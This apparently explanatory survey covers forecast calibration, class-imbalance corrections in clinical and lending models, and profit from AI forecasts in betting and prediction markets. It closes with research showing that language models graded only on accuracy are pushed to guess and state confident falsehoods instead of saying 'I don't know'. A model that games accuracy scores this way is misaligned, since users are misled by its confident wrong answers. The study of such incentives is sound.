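Weights that differ from case to case are harder to undo. If a trader weights each day by the size of the stock's move, the odds of the output equal the expected gain divided by the expected loss. To get the odds of a rise, the trader has to multiply by the average fall and divide by the average rise. For example, a stock that rises 1% nine times in ten and otherwise falls 12% gets an output of 0.43, or odds of 0.75. Multiplying by 12 gives odds of 9, or the correct probability of 90%. But the network doesn't output the average rise and fall, so the trader needs another model to estimate them.

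### What happens to clinical risk estimates

Medical researchers have studied this distortion closely because doctors act on predicted risks. Most of their experiments balance the training data by deleting random patients from the common class, copying random patients from the rare one, or using SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. Weighted losses are less common in this field, according to *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*. But copying a patient has the same effect on the loss as weighting that patient, so the same formula should predict the distortion.

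Balancing the classes in the training data can shift a model's outputs by close to the amount expected from the equivalent class weight. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression to predict whether ovarian tumors were malignant, with training data from 2,695 women, 518 of whom had malignant tumors. Making the two classes equal is like giving malignant cases a weight of 2,177/518, or 4.2. This should raise the log odds by 1.44, so that a woman with a 20% risk gets an output of 51%. On 674 other women, the models trained on balanced data overestimated the log odds by 1.32 to 1.50, while the models trained on the original data were off by 0.06 or less.

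Balancing the data did not help the models rank patients. The AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model. Balancing improved decisions only when the ordinary model's cutoff was kept at 50%. At that cutoff, the ordinary model caught 31% of malignant tumors and correctly cleared 96% of benign ones. Either balancing the data or lowering the ordinary model's cutoff to 19.2% caught 69% to 75% of malignant tumors and cleared 74% to 78% of benign ones.

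A doctor who takes a balanced model's outputs at face value will refer too many women to a specialist. If the doctor refers women whose predicted risk is above 30%, they will include women whose real risk is only a little above 9%. At cutoffs of 30% or higher, the balanced models led to so many needless referrals that referring nobody would have been better.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations with rarer conditions. The measured overestimates are again close to the formula:

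| Share of patients with the condition | Predicted overestimate of log odds | Median overestimate after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.7 or more |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.1 or more |
| 1% | 4.6 | 4.5 or more |

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten real data sets with 605,842 patients, using models from logistic regression to a neural network. Copying rare cases lowered the AUC by 0.002 and SMOTE by 0.01, while deleting common cases made no clear difference to it. The Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

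The neural network predicted which of 253,680 survey respondents had diabetes, and 13.9% did:

| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Overestimate of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.098 | 0.09 |
| Rare cases copied | 0.82 | 0.173 | 1.71 |
| Common cases deleted | 0.82 | 0.183 | 1.83 |
| SMOTE | 0.80 | 0.160 | 1.47 |

The formula predicts an overestimate of 1.82. Forecasting 13.9% for every respondent would give a Brier score of 0.120, so all three balanced networks gave worse probabilities than that constant forecast.

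The one exception on ranking was a random forest, an average of many decision trees, that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Deleting common cases raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

These Brier scores make balancing look worse than it has to be, because Andersen and colleagues did not undo the balancing before they measured the outputs. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) did undo it in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, using a formula like the lender's. In simulations and on data from a stroke trial, the corrected outputs were generally much better calibrated and ranked patients just as well. The harm that remains after correction is therefore mostly the small loss of ranking, but balancing rarely brings a benefit to offset it.

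### Recalibration on held-out cases

If the lender doesn't know the weight, it can estimate the correction from data. It sets aside loans that the network did not see in training, waits for their outcomes, and fits a function that maps outputs to observed default rates. The simplest version shifts all the log odds by the same amount. Platt scaling also multiplies them by a constant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the output rises, so it is more flexible but needs more data.

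Recalibration can repair most of the damage from balancing. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a logistic regression predicted which stroke patients would reach hospital late. Its Brier score at a second hospital was 0.180 when the model was trained with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Recalibrating the SMOTE version on that hospital's outcomes lowered its score to 0.123.

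Shifting every output by the same amount corrects only the average. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tried this with six algorithms in 18 simulated settings in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. The average risk became correct and the Brier scores became similar, but outputs that were too extreme stayed too extreme. In a few settings, random forests and support vector machines (which look for the widest gap between classes) did slightly better with class balancing and recalibration than with neither.

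The lender can recalibrate without knowing its payoffs. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove that isotonic regression produces one set of outputs that does nearly as well, for every proper loss, as the best correction that keeps the order of the cases. They also show that without the restriction on order, no finite sample is enough to estimate how much the people who use a forecast could lose from miscalibration.

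A correction that keeps the order can't repair a wrong order. The omnipredictors paper by Gopalan and colleagues has an example in which the risk depends on two facts, x₁ and x₂, and equals x₁/(x₁ + x₂). When both kinds of error cost the same, the best linear rule draws its line where x₁ = x₂, so it scores each case by x₁ − x₂. Take two applicants:

| x₁ | x₂ | True risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
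| 0.10 | 0.50 | 17% | −0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 34% | −0.45 |

The second applicant is twice as risky but has the lower score. A lender with a 20% cutoff should approve the first and refuse the second, but no recalibration of this score will produce those decisions.

Recalibration also can't create probabilities that a network never formed. If a network is trained directly on the lender's profit, nothing in the training pushes it to output anything except "approve" or "refuse". If it refuses the 150 riskiest applicants and approves the other 850, recalibration turns these outputs into 26.7% and 1.2%. Both numbers are correct, but the lender can't get any others.

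### When the payoffs change

Suppose the lender recovers more money from defaulters, so that a default costs 400 dollars instead of 900. Approving an applicant with risk q now earns 100(1 − q) − 400q = 100 − 500q dollars on average, and the break-even probability rises from 10% to 20%.

Suppose also that the 150 refused applicants consist of two groups, 80 people with a 15% risk and 70 with a 40% risk. Under the old payoffs, the lender was right to refuse both. Under the new payoffs, it should approve the first group, which would earn the lender 25 dollars per person, or 2,000 dollars in total.

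| Model | Outputs for the two groups | What the lender has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 15% and 40% | Move the cutoff from 10% to 20% |
| Trained with a weight of 9 | 0.61 and 0.86 | Undo the weight, or move the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.69 |
| Trained on profit | "Refuse" and "refuse" | Train the network again |

The lender makes a profit of 82,000 dollars with either of the first two models. With the third, it makes 80,000 until it retrains, because the refused applicants have an average risk of 26.7% and approving all of them would lose money.

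The weighted model may do a little worse than the table suggests. With the total weight held constant, a weight of 9 roughly halves the training incentive to distinguish between similar applicants at a risk of 30%.

### When defaults become more common

Balancing the data is really an artificial change in how often defaults happen, and the same arithmetic works for a real change. Suppose a recession raises the default rate from 5% to 10%. If defaulters and good customers each look the way they did before, and only their numbers change, then everyone's odds of default rise by a factor of

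(10/90) / (5/95) = 2.1.

An applicant whose default risk was 10% now has a risk of 19%, and one whose risk was 5% is now at the 10% break-even point. A lender with a calibrated model should therefore refuse everyone whose old output is above 5%. If it instead trained with a weight of 9 on defaults, it should move the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.32. A profit-trained network only separates applicants who were above 10% from those who were below it, so the lender can't use it to find the ones who were between 5% and 10%.

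This correction is wrong if the default rate rises for other reasons. If the lender starts to attract riskier applicants but each kind of applicant is as reliable as before, the old probabilities are still right. If people with the same records default more often because they are losing their jobs, the lender has to recalibrate on recent loans, whose defaults take time to appear.

Someone who uses a model in a new place often can't tell which of these has happened. At the second hospital in the stroke example, even the model trained without SMOTE underestimated the log odds of delay by 0.28, so the real odds were about a third higher than it predicted.

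### Guarantees for many payoffs at once

A forecast with many possible outcomes is a list of probabilities, such as one for each of seven skin conditions. Full calibration means that among patients with the same list, each condition occurs as often as the list predicts. The amount of data needed to check this grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker condition called decision calibration. Start with a family of loss functions that users might have. Let p be the forecast, Y the real outcome, and Ŷ an imaginary outcome drawn at random using the forecast's probabilities. The forecast is decision calibrated if

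average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p))

for every loss ℓ in the family and every decision rule δ that is the best response to some loss in the family.

This guarantees that users can't do better by acting as if they had a different loss from the family, and that they can work out their average loss in advance. A forecast can lead to the right decisions and still give the wrong average loss. If the lender's network outputs 40% for the 150 riskiest applicants and 5% for the other 850, the lender refuses the right people, but it expects to earn 850 × $50 = $42,500 and actually earns $75,000.

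Decision calibration needs less data because people usually have few actions to choose from. A rule with K actions sorts the forecasts into K groups, and only the average error within each group affects the user's expected loss. Zhao and colleagues' method searches for the sorting with the largest errors, shifts the forecasts in each group by the average error, and repeats. The data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes.

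The worst sorting is hard to find, though. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues used a smooth approximation that they could optimize with gradient descent.

The recalibration method was tested on a network that recognized seven skin conditions with about 90% accuracy, using 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each. About five rounds of corrections narrowed the gap between expected and real losses more than a standard recalibration method did. The losses themselves improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that users could predict them better. On photographs with up to 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller and the method overfitted more, but it still raised accuracy by about 0.3%. Random losses are a broad test, but real hospitals'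 losses may be quite different.

Decision calibration compares only rules that act on the forecast. Omniprediction requires the forecast to support decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen set, which can include rules that use the applicant's facts directly. This would solve the problem with the score x₁ − x₂. Gopalan and colleagues report that an omnipredictor built from x₁ and x₂ comes close to the lowest possible loss in that example for any fixed costs of the two errors. It can do this because it isn't limited to a single linear score.

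Omniprediction can also protect subgroups, such as age groups for which doctors might want different losses. A predictor that meets a stricter form of multicalibration competes with the best rule for each group and each loss. The usual ways of building omnipredictors may impose stronger conditions than necessary, and *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) notes that little is known about how much harder those conditions are to meet than omniprediction itself. So far, the support for omniprediction comes more from theorems than from tests with trained networks.

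### When only one decision matters

Researchers who train on payoffs can accept all of this and still argue that the lender doesn't need probabilities. If it only approves or refuses identical loans at a 10% cutoff, it gains nothing from knowing whether a refused applicant's risk is 15% or 40%.

Zhao and colleagues support this reply by proving that, for any one loss with K actions, a decision-calibrated forecast can be turned into one that takes at most K values, is fully calibrated, and leads to the same decisions. For the lender, two values are enough, and any further detail in the forecast has no effect on profit while the payoffs stay fixed.

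A compromise is to make the probabilities accurate near the decision threshold and tolerate errors elsewhere. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* does this after training, with a weighted recalibration. In its simulations, doctors treat patients whose risk is above 30%, and the recalibration gives most weight to patients with risks between 25% and 35%.

The reply is weaker when several people use the same model. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that the right cutoff in medicine depends on the healthcare system and on what each patient wants, so one model has to work at many cutoffs. Being unprepared cost the lender only 2,000 dollars out of 82,000, and it will lose very little if it can retrain its network in a day. But a hospital that bought its model from a company may not be able to retrain it.

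## Whether better forecasts earn more in markets

Firms pay for professional interest-rate forecasts even though a naive rule often does about as well by the usual error measures. To find out why, Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, calculated what traders would have earned from such forecasts. Profit had little to do with the size of the average error and more to do with how often a forecast got the direction of the change right.

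The lender's break-even probability is 10% for every applicant, but in a market it is the price, which changes from one bet to the next and is usually a good forecast itself. In a prediction market, for example, a contract pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose the contract costs 50 cents and the true probability is 60%. A trader buys if the forecast is above the price and sells if it is below.

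| Forecast | Distance from the truth | Trade | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | Buy | 10 cents |
| 90% | 30 points | Buy | 10 cents |
| 45% | 15 points | Sell | −10 cents |

The 90% forecast is the least accurate of the three, but it earns as much as the most accurate because it is on the same side of the price as the true probability. The price is only 10 points from the true probability.

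### Profiting with a forecast worse than the price

*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) makes the same case and argues that traders have an advantage people tend to overlook. A bookmaker has to quote a price for every game, and errors in either direction cost it money. The bettor sees the price first and only has to choose a side. If the truth, the price and the forecast were three random numbers, the bettor would lose only when the price fell between the other two, which would happen a third of the time.

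Real prices are far from random, and a bettor's forecasts tend to be wrong in the same places as the bookmaker's. Hubáček and Šír therefore study the correlation between the two sets of errors. They prove that if the price and the forecast are both right on average, a bettor who stakes the same amount on every bet earns the most when the correlation is −1. The forecast is then too high whenever the price is too low, so the bettor always picks the right side and couldn't earn more even with a perfect forecast.

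Between the extremes, we can work out the profit if the errors follow bell curves. Suppose the price is typically off by 5 points and the forecast by 15.

| Correlation between the errors | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −3.2 cents |
| 0.5 | −0.8 cents |
| 0.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.3 cents |
| −1 | 4.0 cents |

The break-even correlation is the price's typical error divided by the forecast's, here 5/15. A forecast made by adding random noise to the price has exactly this correlation and earns nothing.

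An inaccurate forecast can be profitable only if it contains information that the price lacks. Whenever trading on a forecast earns money on average, the best combination of the forecast and the price is more accurate than the price alone. For example, suppose the forecast is 90%, the price is 50%, and the forecast always errs three times as far as the price, in the opposite direction. Then combining three parts price with one part forecast gives 60%, which is exactly right. A trader can use this combination instead of the forecast alone.

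To get such forecasts from a neural network, Hubáček and Šír change the loss function. Let t be the network's output, m the bookmaker's probability, and y the result, counted as 1 or 0. The loss for each game is

(t − y)² − γ(t − m)².

The first term is the Brier score, and the second rewards distance from the price. If two outputs are equally far from the true probability, the loss is lower for the one farther from the price, which is on the profitable side. The loss isn't proper, so the best output generally differs from the true probability. If the true probability is q, the price is m, and γ is below 1, the best output is m + (q − m)/(1 − γ). This enlarges any difference between the true probability and the price without changing its direction. With γ = 0.4, for example, a true probability of 60% and a price of 50% give a best output of 67%.

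At γ = 1 the squared terms cancel, leaving a constant minus 2t(y − m), where t(y − m) is the profit from buying t contracts at the price m. Raising γ from 0 to 1 therefore shifts training from squared error to profit.

Hubáček and Šír tested this on 9,093 professional basketball games from the 2006 to 2014 seasons, training each time only on earlier seasons. The network's inputs were basic player statistics, which a bookmaker also has. They tried equal stakes and stakes chosen to maximize the expected Sharpe ratio. Bookmakers' favorites won about 69% of the games.

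| γ | Winners predicted correctly | Profit, equal stakes | Profit, Sharpe-ratio stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 67.5% | −3.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 66.2% | −0.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

Up to a point, profit rose as accuracy fell, but a network trained only on profit did badly on both. Adding the bookmaker's odds to the network's inputs raised accuracy at γ = 0 from 67.6% to 68.8% but turned the 0.4% profit into a 0.1% loss, because the forecasts moved closer to the odds.

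The gains are small, though. Equal stakes, the case the theorem covers, lost money at every setting. This is partly because the bookmakers kept a margin of about 2.5% to 4.5%, which the theorem leaves out. The best γ is known only after the games, so 1.7% slightly overstates the method's performance. The standard error of 0.14 points comes from ten training runs that all bet on the same games, so it doesn't measure the luck in those games.

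### Score gap plus divergence

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an exact account of where a trader's profit comes from. For every proper loss, they define a "proper" bet. With the Brier score, a trader whose forecast is p and who faces a price of q buys 2(p − q) contracts on each possible outcome, or sells if the number is negative. The trader's average profit is then

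score gap + divergence − trading costs.

The score gap is how much better the forecast scores than the price, and it is negative if the price is better. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and it is never negative. For the Brier score this is ordinary algebra. If an event turns out as y, then

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)²,

where the left side is the profit on the bet and the square brackets hold the score gap.

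For a price of 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 and a true probability of 0.6, Gu and colleagues add the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", so every figure is twice what the formula gives.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | (0.1² + 0.1²) − (0.3² + 0.3²) | −0.16 |
| Divergence | 0.4² + 0.4² | 0.32 |
| Profit before costs | −0.16 + 0.32 | 0.16 |

The trader buys 0.8 of a "yes" contract and sells 0.8 of a "no" contract, which amounts to 1.6 contracts that each earn 10 cents on average.

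The divergence is the gain from trading at the old price. Some prediction markets set prices with a formula that raises the price as traders buy. If this trader kept buying until the price reached 90 cents, the contracts would cost 70 cents each on average and be worth 60. The total loss would be 16 cents, exactly equal to the score gap. Gu and colleagues prove that under such a formula the cost of moving the price always cancels the divergence, so only a forecast that beats the price can earn money.

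The largest exchanges today, Kalshi and Polymarket, match buyers with sellers instead, and a small order may hardly move the price. A trader with a forecast worse than the market's can profit there only while their bets are too small to push the price toward that forecast.

If costs don't exceed the divergence, the proper bet earns a profit on average whenever the forecast beats the price on the chosen score. Gu and colleagues also prove that it is essentially the only bet with this guarantee, apart from changes like doubling all the stakes. The guarantee is only that the average profit is positive, so other bets may earn more.

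### Why Kelly betting can lose

Many professional bettors size their stakes by the Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956. It gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the forecast is right. For a single contract, the stake is a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of the bettor's wealth, where p is the forecast probability and q is the price. With a forecast of 0.9 and a price of 0.5, the stake is 80%.

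Since the true probability of winning is 0.6, each bet earns 16% of the trader's wealth on average. But a win multiplies that wealth by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2, so a typical run of ten bets, with six wins and four losses, leaves the trader with about 5% of the starting wealth.

| Stake | 100 dollars after six wins and four losses |
|---|---|
| 80% (Kelly, using the forecast) | 5 dollars |
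| 40% | 98 dollars |
| 20% (Kelly, using the truth) | 122 dollars |

A trader can take the favorable side of every bet and still lose nearly everything by staking too much, so bettors often stake only a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount.

Hubáček and Šír show that, without costs, a Kelly bettor's wealth grows at an average rate equal to the forecast's advantage over the price on the logarithmic score, the score that cross-entropy is based on. The bettor therefore makes money over time if the forecast beats the price on that score, but may not if it does so only on the Brier score.

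Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes. A Kelly bettor divides wealth in proportion to the outcomes' forecast probabilities.

| Outcome | Price | Forecast | Truth | Contracts per dollar of wealth | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.8 | −0.56 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The bettor loses 28 cents per dollar of wealth on average, even though the forecast is closer to the truth than the price, with a total squared error of 0.92 against 0.98. The forecast correctly lowers the probability of A but wrongly lowers that of C. Kelly stakes depend on the ratio of forecast to price, and by that measure cutting C from 10% to 4% is a larger change than cutting A from 80% to 64%. The logarithmic score penalizes the same mistake, and on that score the forecast is much worse than the price. The proper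 bet for the Brier score would have earned 14 cents.

Betting only on the outcome where the forecast and the price disagree most can also fail. In another of their examples, the forecast gives an outcome a 61% probability when the price is 10% and the true probability is 5%. The forecast is more accurate than the price overall because it is less wrong about the other outcomes, but a trader who bets only on this one loses money on average.

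### 94,453 forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested these bets on 94,453 forecasts of events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They count 18 AI models, but some are the same model with a different prompt, so there are 14 underlying models. Each forecast at least 600 events that had since been settled. For each forecast, they simulated a trade at the market price at that time and checked what it would have paid.

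The table shows some of the results for bets based on the Brier score. All the numbers are percentages of the money spent.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9 | 15.9 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | 64.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8 |

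Better forecasts generally earned more. Five of the 18 variants scored better than the market, and they had the five highest returns, from 26% to 39%. The 13 that scored worse returned between −7% and 17%, and eight of them lost money.

GPT-5.5 (B) is the only one of those 13 with a return clearly above zero. It made a profit despite scoring worse than the market, but it is a weak example. Its average Brier deficit is 0.0059, with a margin of error that includes zero, so it may have been as accurate as the market. The margin of error on its return runs from 2% to 33%. If 13 independent models all had a true return of zero, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one of them looked this good.

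How the money was spread affected returns almost as much as the forecasts did. Equal stakes on every market would have earned Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) about 9% instead of 39%. Kelly betting with borrowing allowed wiped out the bankroll for 17 of the 18 variants. For the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, it returned more than twelve times the starting money, with a very large margin of error.

Forecasters with the same accuracy can also lose very different amounts. Gu and colleagues made four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score, slightly worse than the market's, on 27,516 real markets. With Brier-based bets, the one that stayed close to the price lost 77%, and the one whose forecasts were most spread out lost 30%. A forecaster who stays close to the price has little divergence from it to offset a worse score. When all four instead beat the market's Brier score by the same amount, they made between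 38% and 49%.

The main weakness of the test is its simulated trades, which used real buying and selling prices but assumed that any amount was for sale at those prices. That assumption favors the divergence, the part of the profit that price movements reduce. One of the five co-authors also works at Kalshi's research arm, and an exchange has an interest in showing that good forecasters can make money there.

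Gu and colleagues also ran a live trial on Kalshi with 200 dollars and the model Gemini 3. After 26 days and 236 filled orders, the account held 361 dollars, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. Fees were 26 dollars. The result could easily be luck, because the trial's Sharpe ratio was 3.35 and has a standard error of almost 4 over so short a period. They report a narrower range for the ratio, from 0.9 to 6.1, and say they wanted to see whether the method survives real trading conditions, not to prove a reliable profit.

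The live trial also provides little evidence about trading on forecasts worse than the market price. In the trial's breakdown, 72 of the 80 points came from the score gap and only 8 from the divergence.

### Bets go where the forecast is wrong

A trader bets when the forecast differs from the price. Either could be wrong, but if the price is usually more accurate, most large differences come from errors in the forecast.

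Suppose every horse in a series of races has a 10% chance of winning and is priced accordingly, and a model randomly gives half of them 5% and half 15%. Its forecasts are correct on average, but it bets only on the horses it gives 15%, and 10% of those win. The model looks overconfident on its bets although it isn't overconfident in general. Economists call this the winner's curse.

*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in horse racing. AI models forecast 324 Japanese races from early 2024 without seeing the odds. A betting rule then backed a model's top pick whenever the model's probability made the bet look profitable at those odds. For the bets the rule selected, GLM-5.3-Flash forecast an average 16.8% chance of winning, but 5.2% won, which is about 22 of 422 bets compared with the 71 its forecasts implied.

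DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows that the selection is to blame. Both rows come from the same model and the same races:

| Bets | Average forecast | Share that won |
|---|---|---|
| All top picks | 17.9% | 22.1% |
| Top picks the rule chose to back | 17.5% | 7.2% |

Over all the races, this model's forecasts were too low. The rule picked horses with almost the same forecasts but long odds, and the long odds were justified. All nine models that Xie and colleagues examined this way were overconfident on their chosen bets. The size of the stakes made little difference, as equal stakes would have lost GLM-5.3-Flash 55%, compared with 56% under the original rule.

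All 29 models in the main comparison lost money on average, with losses ranging from 3% to 68% of the bankroll. The racing authority's cut of about 20% explains part of these losses. None of the models forecast as well as the closing odds. The profit rankings mean little because a few winning tickets can decide the result over 324 races.

Xie and colleagues also showed five models the odds. The models' forecasts improved a great deal and became almost equal to the market's. GPT-6 Astra's average gain over a uniform guess rose from 0.52 to 0.70 on a logarithmic scale, but its return on equal stakes fell from −5% to −23%. It had started to back the favorite nearly every time, which loses roughly the authority's cut. In the profit formula, a forecast that copies the price has no score gap and no divergence, so only the costs remain.

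Accuracy and profit also diverged in forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four AI assistants to search the web before each of the 104 matches, give probabilities, and decide how to bet up to 100 virtual dollars. The betting market's Brier score was 0.4688, better than that of any of the four assistants.

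| Assistant | Brier score | Bets against the market's favorite | Return on all bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 58% | −18% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 5% | 10% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 36% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 14% | 4% |

Of the four models, Claude made the best forecasts and was the only one to lose money. It mentioned the market in every forecast but bet against the favorite more than half the time, and those bets lost 24%. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money on bets against the favorite. Grok gained 33% on such bets, but it made only five, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

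Favorites did unusually well in this tournament. Betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have earned about 10%, so anyone who avoided favorites was likely to lose. Claude placed only 73 bets, and with equal stakes the standard error of its return would be around 14 percentage points. The ranking of the four could well change in another tournament.

In the simulated Kalshi and Polymarket trades, the best models earned more when they staked more on larger disagreements with the market price. But in a separate analysis of 12 models, Gu and colleagues found that seven won more than half their bets when their forecasts were close to the price, and less than 30% when their forecasts were 50 points away. All seven lost money. The only two profitable models, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, kept most of their forecasts within 5 points of the price, and their win rates didn't fall as the gap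 widened.

### Choosing a model by its calibration

A bettor with several models usually can't tell in advance which will be profitable. Walsh and Joshi (2024), in *Machine Learning for Sports Betting*, compared choosing models by calibration with choosing them by accuracy. They trained models on several seasons of professional basketball and bet on one more season at published odds. Choosing by calibration gave an average return of about 35%, while choosing by accuracy gave a loss of about 35%.

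There is good reason to expect a difference in this direction, because accuracy only measures whether the predicted winner won. A model that gives a team 55% gets the same credit as one that gives it 95%, but a bettor who can buy at 70 cents needs to know which probability is right. The size of the difference is hard to believe as a general result, though. Hubáček and Šír never found a profit above 2% over nine seasons of the same sport, and a single season leaves a lot of room for luck.

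Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a profit, because a forecast that copies a well-calibrated price is equally well calibrated but gives the bettor no reason to bet. The seven models in the analysis by Gu and colleagues had an average calibration error of 0.024 and lost 8.6%. Three other models had a larger error, 0.082, but lost less, 7.2%. At the World Cup, Gemini's top picks were the best calibrated of the four assistants', but it earned less than Grok and ChatGPT.

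## Payoffs for right, wrong and withheld answers in language models

A language model that is unsure of an answer can say "I don't know", just as a bettor with no edge can decline to bet. Whether the model learns to do so depends on the payoffs for right, wrong and withheld answers during training. Developers set these payoffs in reinforcement learning, which makes responses that score above their group's average more likely, as in the forecasting experiment with GPT-OSS-120B.

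### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability q of being right earns q points on average by answering and 0 by withholding. Answering therefore gives a higher average score whenever q is above zero, even if the model is guessing a stranger's birthday.

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. Answering earns on average

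q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L,

which is positive when q is above L/(1 + L). To put the break-even point at a chosen threshold t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty, which gives L = t/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
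| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The lender is in the last row because, with a 10% cutoff for defaults, it approves only applicants who are more than 90% likely to repay.

If a model scores one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong answer and t points for "I don't know", then answering with probability q of being right scores q points on average and withholding scores t. The two options break even when q = t.

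### Accuracy-only grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. Some errors come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a body of text. These errors occur even if the text contains no mistakes, because many facts follow no pattern. Their theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

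Later training could teach a language model to withhold uncertain answers. But most of the tests that developers use to compare models count only right answers, so a model that always guesses outranks an otherwise identical one that withholds uncertain answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

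OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, gives an example from the company's GPT-5 system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. The test was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns apply the penalties to those results, per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score, penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
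|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 | −651 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats the more careful model by two percentage points, although it makes almost three times as many errors. Even with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the more careful model scores lower than a model that never answers, because only 46% of the answers it gives are right.

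In a later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two inconsistent. The table works out the three shares, in percent, from the scores they report:

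| Model | Right, wrong, withheld | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 28, 1 | 61, 9, 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 44, 7 | 42, 14, 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 47, 4 | 36, 15, 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 30, 33 | 34, 20, 46 |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, as some school exams do. When they did this, the models withheld more answers at higher thresholds, and the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero. Without the safeguard, all four models still scored lower at penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by withholding every answer.

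The incentive to guess follows arithmetically from the scoring, but the survey of benchmarks doesn't show how strongly it shapes the models that companies release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it withheld half its answers and so scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor.

### Training with a penalty

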